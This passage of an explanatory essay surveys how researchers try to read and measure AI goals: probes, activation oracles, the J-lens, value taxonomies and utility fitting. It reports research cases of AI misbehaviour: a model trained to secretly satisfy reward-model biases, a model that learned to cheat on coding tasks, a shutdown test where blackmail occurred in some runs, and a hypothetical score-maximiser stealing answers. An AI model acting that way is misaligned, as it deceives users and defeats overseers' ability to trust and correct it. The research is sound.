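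A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with about 39% at best for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe correctly marked the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the map. But it also marked many nearby squares as the goal, and fewer than a third of the squares it marked were correct. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two squares from the real goal, even on the largest maps. The model therefore seems to represent the goal's location only approximately.

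A goal can become harder to read from a model's activations while the model is still pursuing it. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The poster for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows that the share of goal squares the probe recognised fell from 83% to 56%. The researchers think that reasoning makes the activations encode less about the map's layout and more about the next move. This fits with results from other probes, which predicted the model's upcoming moves.

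Another probe estimated how many steps the model still had to take, which is a distance from the current state to a goal rather than between two goals. Its estimates were off by about three steps on average, and by slightly less after the model had reasoned.

The researchers also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded maps, and on average 82.5% matched. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. This supports the idea that the model often failed because it represented the map incorrectly rather than because it lacked the goal. The evidence is only moderate, because the model's moves generally matched the real map better than the decoded one. Two of the four possible moves are also often equally good on an open map, so some mistakes would fit even a wrong map by chance.

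Finding the information did not make the model easy to control. The researchers replaced some activations with those from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. Doing this at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The move did change when they replaced activations at every layer and chose the right positions in the text.

The probe's task was also easier than an alignment probe's would be, because the prompt marked the goal with a letter and the probe had to find that letter's position. A probe for the position of a useless key might have worked equally well. Because the probe had no category for keys, its reconstruction of the map could not show the object that was leading the model away from the goal. Developers looking for an unwanted goal face the same problem if they don't know which categories to include.

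### Curved representations

A linear probe can miss information that is present in a model, because the information may lie along a curve. For example, language models represent the months of the year as a loop, according to *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an article by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. January lies between December and February, and July is on the far side.

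On a loop like this, straight-line distance understates large differences. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, the straight line from January to July is only 3.9 times as long as the line from January to February, although July is six times as many months away. The midpoint of the line from January to July is the centre of the circle, which does not correspond to any month.

Goodfire tested whether such curves matter by training a model to predict images of a car moving in a valley. The model's representations of the car's position formed a curve, and moving the activations along it moved the car smoothly up and down the hill in the predicted images. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve often produced garbled images. Some of these lines also crossed another part of the curve, which made the car jump to an unrelated place.

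If a model represents its degree of caution along a curve, steering it in a straight line from reckless towards timid may not pass through moderate caution. Two very different degrees of caution could also be a short straight-line distance apart, just as two points on a coiled rope can touch although they are metres apart along it. Measuring along the curve avoids this, but researchers first need examples from enough points along the curve to find it. Concepts known to be represented this way include numbers, colours and dates, but we don't yet know whether goals have similar shapes.

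### Asking another model

Some newer methods describe activations in words instead of coordinates. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a model playing Taboo, which has to help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The researchers record the model's activations and add them to the oracle's activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. They then ask the oracle what the model's goal is, and it answers in ordinary language.

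The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about instructions the original model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after a set of activations. During training it received activations only from the original model, but the researchers later used it to examine versions of that model that had been trained further.

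The oracle named the secret Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. When a model followed a hidden instruction it had decoded from its prompt, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A 21% success rate is still far too low for a developer to trust a single answer.

The researchers also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. An auditor who used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice without recognising that the model was misaligned. A higher score may not have been possible, because the researchers had mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, which removed most of the broader misalignment.

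Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and does not indicate when it is unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also take a shortcut by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. If a user has just mentioned poison, an oracle might mention poison regardless of what the model intends to do. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on secrets that did not appear in the text.

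An oracle can also miss information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no harmful goal, a developer therefore cannot conclude that the model has none. Answers in words also don't provide a distance between goals. Converting them into sentence embeddings would provide one, but it would measure how similar the descriptions are, not how similar the goals are.

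### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method that needs no second model. It is meant to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

The researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at a middle layer would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts, which removes most of what is specific to any one text. The average is a matrix *J* that translates activations *h* from the middle layer into the terms of the final layer. The model has a matrix *W* that turns final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary, so the researchers can rank words by computing *W* × *J* × *h*, with some rescaling.

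When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared high on the list just before the model named it. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equally large rugby component, the model named rugby instead.

The *J-space* is the set of activations that researchers can build from a few of these word directions, usually 25 at most. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and only 6% to 7% of the vector for a typical concept, such as a particular animal, lies in it. Yet when the researchers used just that part to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they used the rest of the vector.

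This is a problem for simple distances between activations. Two concept vectors that match outside the J-space but have nothing in common inside it would be only about 22 degrees apart, even though the model might report completely different thoughts. To reflect what the model would report, a distance would have to give the J-space much more weight. However, the researchers do not claim that all harmful planning passes through the J-space, and a well-practised behaviour might bypass it. The J-lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

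### Auditing a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a secret objective, which was to satisfy the biases of reward models without telling the user. *Reward models* are networks that score a language model's replies during training. The researchers taught the model that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then tested whether teams of auditors with different levels of access to the model's inner workings could discover the objective.

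The J-lens detected signs of this objective in everyday conversations. Researchers gave the model three kinds of prompts: neutral ones (such as a multiplication problem), ones related to one of the biases (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), and questions about itself. For all three, "reward" and "bias" were often among the J-lens's 25 highest-ranked words at the start of the model's reply. Neither word appeared for a similar model without the hidden objective. The *logit lens*, a simpler technique that skips the translation by *J*, found neither word even in the model with the objective.

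This is useful evidence of something unusual, but the two words do not identify the goal, since a model trying to remove bias from its answers might produce them too. The researchers also knew which words to count. An auditor who did not would see them among many ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant", and would have to work out that they mattered.

The J-lens also revealed warning signs in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Even when a user asked for an ordinary program, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly as the model began its reply. But these words were already common after the model had been trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before it learned to cheat on real tasks. The training on real tasks strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it.

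### Having a concept and pursuing a goal

The main objection to reading goals this way is that finding a direction for a concept does not show that the model pursues it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was also having an affair. Words such as "leverage" and "threatening" appeared in its J-space before it replied, but it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of the test.

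Telling a model to avoid a concept can make the concept appear in its activations. When researchers told models not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, words related to the bridge still appeared in the J-space. A developer who relied only on the presence of a concept could not tell whether the model had been told to pursue it or to ignore it.

A direction for "goodness" seems closer to a goal, because a model could use it to compare its options. Suppose the model's score for an option along this direction is 0.9 when a care robot considers asking a patient before giving a medicine, and 0.4 when the robot considers hiding the medicine in food. These scores measure how good the model rates each option, but the content of the goal lies in the weights that turn a description of an option into a score, and that score might not depend at all on whether a confused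 patient consents. Each score gives one entry in a utility vector like Ana's or Carla's, so recovering the whole goal would require a score for every outcome that matters, including those nobody has thought to test.

The same gap affects proposals, such as the one in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, to give a model a goal by picking one of its concepts. Even after researchers find the concept of human welfare inside a model, something must connect it to the part of the model that chooses actions, so that the model promotes welfare instead of just recognising it.

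Interventions best answer this objection because they test what a representation does. In the blackmail test, the J-space also contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model knew it was in a test. When researchers removed the directions for these words, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so the representation clearly affected what the model did.

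Another experiment changed the contents of the J-space through training. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks to ask questions such as what the most honest course of action would be, and trained it only on thoughtful answers to those questions. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" had entered the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This result is hard to explain if the model's concept of honesty played no part in its decisions.

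But an intervention can change behaviour without changing the goal. Removing "fake" and "fictional" changed the model's beliefs about its situation, and the blackmail that followed may reflect priorities it already had. Similarly, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. A network that can't see any cheese will stop going to it, even if its goal is still to reach cheese. Levine raised the same problem about the drone in traffic, which might have a harmful goal or a bad map. Researchers who look inside the system still have to decide whether the part they edited represents a goal or a belief.

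With a language model, researchers could check whether an edit changes the model's goal, its beliefs, or both. If the edit changes only the goal, the model should stop heading for the target but still answer correctly when asked where the target is. If the model also gives the wrong location, the edit has probably changed its beliefs. Training a model against any internal measure can make that measure less reliable, since the model may learn to represent the same goal in a form the measure does not detect.

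## Axes taken from theories of human values and goals

A developer who could read a model's goal would still need axes on which to record it. The developer could borrow them from psychologists, who have long studied how people's aims differ. Several recent attempts to place language models in a space of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory.

### Schwartz's ten values

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from people's biological needs, the needs of social interaction and what groups need to survive.

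| Value | What it aims at | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
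| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |

The Schwartz Value Survey measures these values by having people rate 56 or 57 items, such as equality or pleasure, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance), and the score for each value is the average rating of its items. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people instead read descriptions of 40 people, such as one who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how similar they are to each. Either survey produces a list of ten scores for each person, one per value.

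Some people rate everything highly, so Schwartz corrects for how they use the scale. The usual method is to subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If two people both score 4 on power, but one averages 5 across all items and the other averages 3, their corrected scores are −1 and +1.

The ten values form a circle in the order of the table, with power next to security. Researchers find this order by calculating how strongly people's ratings of each pair of items correlate, then drawing a map on which closely correlated items are near each other. People who care a lot about power tend to care about achievement too, so those values are neighbours, while universalism lies on the opposite side. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. Two perpendicular lines summarise the circle, one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence and the other between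 openness to change and conservation.

Each point on this map is a value, while a person's goal is a point in the ten-dimensional space of scores. Ordinary distance in that space doesn't depend on where the values sit on the circle. Suppose three people give every value a 3, except that one gives power a 5, another gives achievement a 5 and the third gives universalism a 5. The straight-line distance between any two of them is 2.83, although in the theory power and achievement are similar and universalism is opposed to both. We could instead subtract each person's average for power and achievement from their average for universalism and benevolence. The results are −1, −1 and +1, which fit the circle but no longer distinguish the first two people.

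The ten values are also hard to separate. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz) describes problems with the 21-question version in the European Social Survey. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, did not distinguish all ten values well. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) combined 318 studies and sorted the countries into eight clusters, two of which did not fit the circle. Schwartz (2012) stresses that the values form a continuum, and divides it into 19 values instead of ten. So the number of axes is partly a matter of convenience.

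The scores predict some behaviour. In an experiment that Schwartz describes, 90 students divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner, and could cooperate by giving up a little so that the partner received the maximum. Of those who scored high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups, including students who scored high on both. A developer would therefore need to know a system's whole value profile, not just whether it values benevolence. The correlations with cooperation were modest, at 0.38 for benevolence and −0.37 for power.

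### Taxonomies of goals

Grouzet and colleagues (2005) mapped goals directly in *The Structure of Goal Contents Across 15 Cultures*, asking 1,854 undergraduates how important 11 kinds of goal were to them. The goals also formed a circle, and two dimensions described it well. One runs from intrinsic goals, such as self-acceptance and close relationships, to extrinsic ones, such as money and image. The other runs from goals that go beyond the self, such as spirituality, to physical ones, such as pleasure.

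A survey can find axes only for the goals its designers include. Wilkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, tried to avoid this problem by starting from the dictionary, on the theory that people coin words for the differences that matter to them. They reduced about 140,000 English nouns to 1,060 that could name a goal, asked people how committed they were to these goals, and used factor analysis to group the answers. They found four factors: prominence (such as status and wealth), inclusiveness (openness to all kinds of people), negativity prevention (avoiding conflict and other harm) and tradition.

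The taxonomies overlap, since prominence resembles Schwartz's self-enhancement and tradition appears in both. But they would give different distances. Two people who differ only in how much they want to avoid conflict would differ along a single axis in Wilkowski's space, while Schwartz's would spread the difference over parts of security and conformity.

### Scoring a language model's replies

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) applies Schwartz's theory to language models in a way very close to the alignment proposal. It describes a ten-dimensional space in which developers would choose a target vector, measure where a model's behaviour falls, and train the model to reduce the distance between the two. The target could come from experts, a national survey or an individual user's questionnaire.

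Yao and colleagues scored models' replies instead of giving the models questionnaires, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers. They collected 2,500 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, with two replies to each from various models. GPT-4 judged whether each reply supported (+1), opposed (−1) or was unrelated to (0) each of 58 specific items, such as those that make up benevolence. It used five different prompts, and the majority verdict became the label. Where the five verdicts disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology decided. The researchers then converted the labels into scores on the ten values. This first version of the dataset contains 5,000 replies, each with a vector of ten scores.

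One of the questions is how much hitmen cost. A reply that warns against hiring one and offers help scores +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. A reply that lists prices scores +1 on achievement, because it completes the task, and −1 on conformity and security. Suppose the target is +1 on conformity, security, benevolence and universalism, and 0 on everything else. The straight-line distance to the target is then 1 for the warning and √11, or about 3.3, for the price list.

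This distance works for the hitman question, but it would mislead a developer who compared replies to different questions. A reply that gives the time of a train involves none of the ten values, so its vector is all zeros and its distance from the target is 2. That is twice the warning's distance, even though there is nothing wrong with the reply. A 0 here means that the value did not come up, whereas in Schwartz's surveys it means that a person doesn't care about the value.

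To score new replies automatically, Yao and colleagues trained several models on the labels. The best, based on Llama-2-7B, was right 83.2% of the time. It did well on values that were rare in the data, such as hedonism (93.5%) and stimulation (94.4%), for which guessing "no connection" is usually right. It did worse on security (71.6%) and benevolence (63.0%), which matter more for safety. If its mistakes on the ten values were independent, it would get the whole vector right for only about one reply in seven.

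Averages over many replies are more reliable. When five models answered 500 new provocative questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best and Vicuna-13B did worst, as they did on two existing measures of safety. In their vectors, the weaker models scored lower on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. Training a model to minimise the distance would be riskier than using the distance to compare models. The model could learn to give whichever replies the evaluator overrates, just as the medical assistant found the one overrated treatment.

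### Stated values, expressed values and survey answers

A model may endorse a value when asked and then act against it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures this gap with two vectors over Schwartz's ten values, one for the values a model states and one for those its dialogue expresses. The distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences on the ten axes, rescaled. If a model endorses benevolence (+1) and is neutral about power (0), but its dialogue opposes benevolence (−1) and supports power (+1), the differences on these two axes add up to 3 before rescaling. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) makes a related distinction between the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses because a prompt tells it to.

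Other researchers use Schwartz's values to set a target for a model. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes profiles from people's survey answers and tests whether a model's replies favour the same values when values conflict. Another language model judges the replies. The paper notes that inferring values from text is harder than asking people about their own, and that even trained annotators agree only moderately. A short distance between a person's profile and the model's may therefore mean only that the judge and the model interpret the same words in the same way.

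Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 language models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in one space with Schwartz's ten values as its axes. Each model answered 150,000 questions across 625 scenarios, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. The closed models they list had an average distance of 0.984 from the average person, and the open ones 0.752, compared with a human baseline of 0.527. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest, at 1.505.

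Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models cluster in a small region outside the range of human values. The largest distance they found between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their closest country. But it is not unusual for a person to be far from the average too. When the researchers sorted people into five types, the centre of the rarest type, about 10% of respondents, was 0.691 from the average person, further than Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608.

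Some of the distance between a model and the average person may also come from a general habit of giving high or low ratings. One of the five human types, with 24% of respondents, scored low on all ten values. That would be impossible if the researchers had subtracted each person's average rating, because nobody can score below their own average on every value.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's answers varied between repetitions and between scenarios, so they represent each model as a cloud of points rather than a single point. Scenarios that put the model under pressure changed its scores for power, stimulation and hedonism a lot, but had little effect on universalism and benevolence. The stability of those two scores is encouraging if the answers reflect what a model would do, but a model that has learned which answers people approve of would also endorse benevolence in every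 scenario.

### Goals that no person has

Schwartz's list seems fairly complete for people. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought it might have missed, and none of these revealed an eleventh value. But axes that cover the differences among people may still miss ways that machines differ from us.

Factor analysis and correlation maps can only find axes along which the respondents vary. If a thousand people were asked how important it is to keep the air breathable, and all of them gave the same answer, their answers would not correlate with anything and so would not produce an axis. An AI system that didn't care whether the air was breathable would differ from everyone who took the survey, but the resulting space would have no axis to represent that difference.

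Suppose an AI system aims to get the highest possible score on tests, by any means. When it answers exam questions honestly because it has no chance to cheat, an evaluator like Yao and colleagues' might give its replies +1 for achievement and 0 for everything else. A system that wants to do well honestly would get the same vector, so the distance between the two would be zero. If the first system later steals the answers and the evaluator notices, its score for conformity falls to −1. Advice to an ambitious young lawyer to ignore the office dress code might also get +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity.

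A questionnaire would not help much. Achievement in Schwartz's theory means success by social standards, and people who cheat in exams usually want others to think they are clever. The system's goal is only the number, and a survey can't record that difference. The scale also stops at 7, so a student who gives up weekends to study and a system that would shut down a hospital for one more mark could both give success the top rating. Honest answers might still produce a strange profile, with a 7 for achievement and 0 for everything else, but a system that would do anything for a score would presumably give whichever answers scored best.

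### For whom, at what cost and for what reason

Even a complete list of human values would leave open whose values should count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) proposes axes that describe the relationship between a system and the people it affects. These axes come from economists' work on the *principal–agent problem*, in which one party (the principal), such as a shareholder, delegates a task to another (the agent), such as a manager.

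LaCroix's *objectives* axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants. The *information* axis concerns how well people can observe and verify what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns the range of people with a stake in the system, who may want different things. LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because an improvement on one does not guarantee an improvement on another, but the axes interact. For example, a predictive policing system that learns from biased arrest records has a flawed objective. The records also hide the bias, and the communities that suffer most from it have the least power to correct the system.

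On this account, two copies of a system can have identical goal vectors but be aligned to different degrees if only one works where people can check its decisions. LaCroix argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and that institutions have to keep negotiating the answer. The distance to a target vector can inform those negotiations, but it doesn't determine who sets the target.

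LaCroix treats an AI system's values as the objective function that people program into it, so the objectives axis compares that function with what people want. This comparison leaves out Levine's point that an agent often doesn't adopt its training reward as its goal. For example, a model could learn to pursue test scores even if its developers wrote a good objective.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that common ways of representing values leave out people's reasons. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, but a list of preferences looks the same in both cases. The paper also criticises unstructured written principles, because vague wording can fail in new situations. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming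 one.

Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which would distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and pressure, and record how values support one another. Suppose two patients both rate health 6 out of 7. One wants to live as long as possible, while the other wants to be well enough to play with her children. Their coordinates match, but they might choose differently about a drug that would add two years of life but leave them too tired to get out of bed. A thick model would record why each patient values health, and so could predict the difference.

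Schwartz's axes partly meet this objection because they name values instead of recording choices. But ten ratings can't express reasons, such as "because" or "in order to". Edelman and colleagues accept that a utility function could in principle include such reasons, but only if the description of each situation were impractically long. The example of the guard's 20 doors has the same trade-off, since a reward could express more goals if it used a much longer list of numbers. Thick models are still mostly theoretical, and it isn't clear how to measure the distance between two networks of reasons.

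### What a partial map can detect

Despite these objections, an incomplete set of axes can still be useful. Suppose two goals differ by 3 on Schwartz's ten axes taken together, and by 4 on axes that nobody has thought of. The full straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Including the missing axes can increase the distance but never reduce it, provided nobody rescales the vectors. If the readings are accurate, a large distance on the known axes is therefore a warning that the goals differ, but a small distance doesn't show that they are similar.

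Yao and colleagues' results support this limited use. Safe and unsafe replies mostly fell in different parts of their space. They could also use the same ten values to describe an example of manipulation at work, a risk that existing tests did not list. A developer could use such a space to catch a model that has become indifferent to other people's safety, even if it would miss the system whose main goal is high test scores.

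Developers can also add axes. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses prompts to make a model express chosen values from Schwartz's list, suggests that its method could also be applied to malevolence. An axis for getting high scores by any means would be just as easy to name, but somebody would have to think of it first, and an evaluator would have to recognise the goal in replies that look like good work.

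## Axes found by analysing models

Researchers can measure AI models and calculate the axes along which the measurements vary most, rather than borrow axes from psychology that describe how people differ. The usual method is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on.

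Suppose four models score (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6) for honesty and caution. Their average is (5, 5). The scores vary most along the diagonal on which honesty and caution rise together, so this diagonal is the first component. The second component is the diagonal on which one score rises as the other falls. Squared distances from the average add up to 36 along the first diagonal and 4 along the second, so the first component explains 90% of the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Keeping only the first component would reduce each model's two scores to one, but the models at (6, 4) and (4, 6) would then have the same score.

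The directions PCA finds come without names. A researcher might look at the models at either end of the first direction and call that direction "conscientiousness".

### Utilities from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models released in 2024 or earlier. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question described two outcomes, and the model had to answer A or B to show which it would prefer. The researchers asked each question ten times in each order, because some models favour one letter whatever it stands for.

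To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if less poverty has a mean utility of 1.2, a kayak has 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose less poverty with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones. It needs only about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, because each outcome's utility helps to predict many choices.

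Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of its answers to new questions, compared with 50.3% for a chooser that answered at random. This accuracy tended to be higher for models that scored better on a test of general knowledge. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options were circular.

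The utilities also predicted other measurements. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Linear probes on larger models' activations predicted the utilities almost as well as the direct fit did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities reflect more than a habit of answering A or B, although naming a painting is a statement, not an action.

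### Comparing models and setting a target

Each model's mean utilities form a vector of 500 numbers. Mazeika and colleagues compared these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspect this is because developers train large models on much the same text.

They also computed utilities for 150 US policy proposals, and had a language model answer the same questions in the roles of more than 30 politicians and party averages. In a PCA of all these vectors, the first component explained 74.0% of the variance and the second 8.8%. The first component clearly ran from the political left to the right, although the PCA used no information about political parties. Most of the AI models lay close together.

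But the first axis PCA finds depends on the sample. The simulated politicians differ mainly on a left-right axis, so PCA found that axis first. Since the AI models cluster tightly, a difference among them would add little to the total variance even if it mattered to their developers. PCA run on the models alone might put a different axis first.

The researchers then tried to move a model towards a target, the vote of a simulated citizens' assembly. This makes the study one of the most complete attempts at the alignment proposal. For each question, a language model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and the share who voted for an outcome became the target probability. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to match these probabilities while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions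 rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On the political map, the trained model moved away from the cluster of other models.

The new questions were an easy test in that they paired outcomes from the same list of 373 as the training questions. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so the model had almost certainly seen every test outcome in other pairs. After training, the model named its highest-utility option in only 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%. A developer could therefore move the measured vector most of the way to the target and still not know what the model would do when it writes freely.

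### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey answers measure a stable property of a model. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes, such as listing the options backwards, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114).

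Indirect measurements were unstable too. The researchers had models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. When models were asked for reasons before giving a rating, their preference between long-term and short-term thinking shifted by 0.77 on the researchers' measure of effect size, but their preference about hierarchy barely changed (0.015). When models were prompted to answer as people from 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. Optimising the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94.

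Khan and colleagues also examined the most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* lives in each country. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others.

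The exchange rate is sensitive to small errors because it is an exponential. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is 2.3. If *a* were 0.5, the same gap in *b* would make a hundred American lives equal to one Japanese life. A model whose utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives can therefore appear to have an enormous bias because of a modest preference.

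Mazeika and colleagues reply to part of this criticism. They argue that a model forced to choose may express indifference by always picking A, or always picking B. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this habit into a 50–50 preference, and the fitted utilities predicted new answers much better with this averaging. They also repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with different wording and labels, and after long passages of software code. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly.

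Both sets of results can be right, because a strong correlation over many outcomes is compatible with a complete reversal among a few. Suppose 500 utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and ten of them, for lives in different countries, are each 0.1 above or below a common level. Reversing the model's ranking of those ten countries would still leave a correlation of 0.9996 between the old and new utilities. The robustness checks are therefore better evidence for broad rankings, such as preferring less poverty to a kayak, than for exchange rates between nearly equal outcomes.

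The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally either. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and a slightly prejudiced person might also tick "no preference". Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some circumstances and don't consider such evaluations fundamentally invalid. To tell whether the bias matters, researchers would need to watch how a model allocates something of value, without asking it about countries.

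### Directions for single values

The value vectors in *may research note* come from activations instead of answers. The similarity between two vectors predicted how training a model on one value would affect the other, with a correlation of about 0.32.

To measure these effects, the researchers trained a model on one of nine rules at a time, such as avoiding white lies or stereotypes. The training examples were dilemmas in which the rule conflicted with another value, such as the user's autonomy. For each of the other rules, they then calculated what fraction of the gap to full compliance the training had closed. If a model avoided white lies in 60% of dilemmas at first, and in 70% after training against stereotypes, the gain was (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. When they repeated the same training with different examples, the results had a correlation of only about 0.8 with the original ones,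 so part of the effect was noise.

With only 72 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 even if the pairs were independent, and they are not fully independent because each rule appears in 16 of them. The pairs also count each direction separately, but the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict a difference between them. For example, training against false impressions might greatly reduce white lies, because a white lie creates a false impression, while training against white lies might do little about misleading statistics.

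Still, the vectors predicted these effects better than *sentence embeddings*, which compare the wording of the values. This matters for plans that start from the embeddings of phrases, as TristanTrim's does. When the researchers mapped 20 values, they saw one dimension running from duties to do good to duties to avoid harm. They also saw what seemed to be a second dimension, running from values about individual users to values about society. Maps from two different models were highly similar.

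Their list originally contained 21 values. They could not find a vector for "The AI shouldn't act in a way that threatens humanity", because this required examples of models violating the value, which the models refused to produce. A method that depends on eliciting bad behaviour may therefore leave out the axes that matter most to safety.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters a language model can play. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had three models answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. A judge discarded replies that did not take on the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, much as persona vectors are computed for traits.

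Each of these vectors has thousands of coordinates, but between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, were enough to explain 70% of the variance among them. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end of the first component, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other. The model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant was almost at the consultant's end of this component, but nearer the middle of the next nine.

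The first component was almost the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues compared the positions of roles along it and found a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the third component, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either. The researchers named these components by inspecting the roles at each end, and put question marks after several of the names. They labelled Qwen's third component, which had caregiver at one end and hacker at the other, "empathetic to blunt", but "lawful to criminal" might fit as well.

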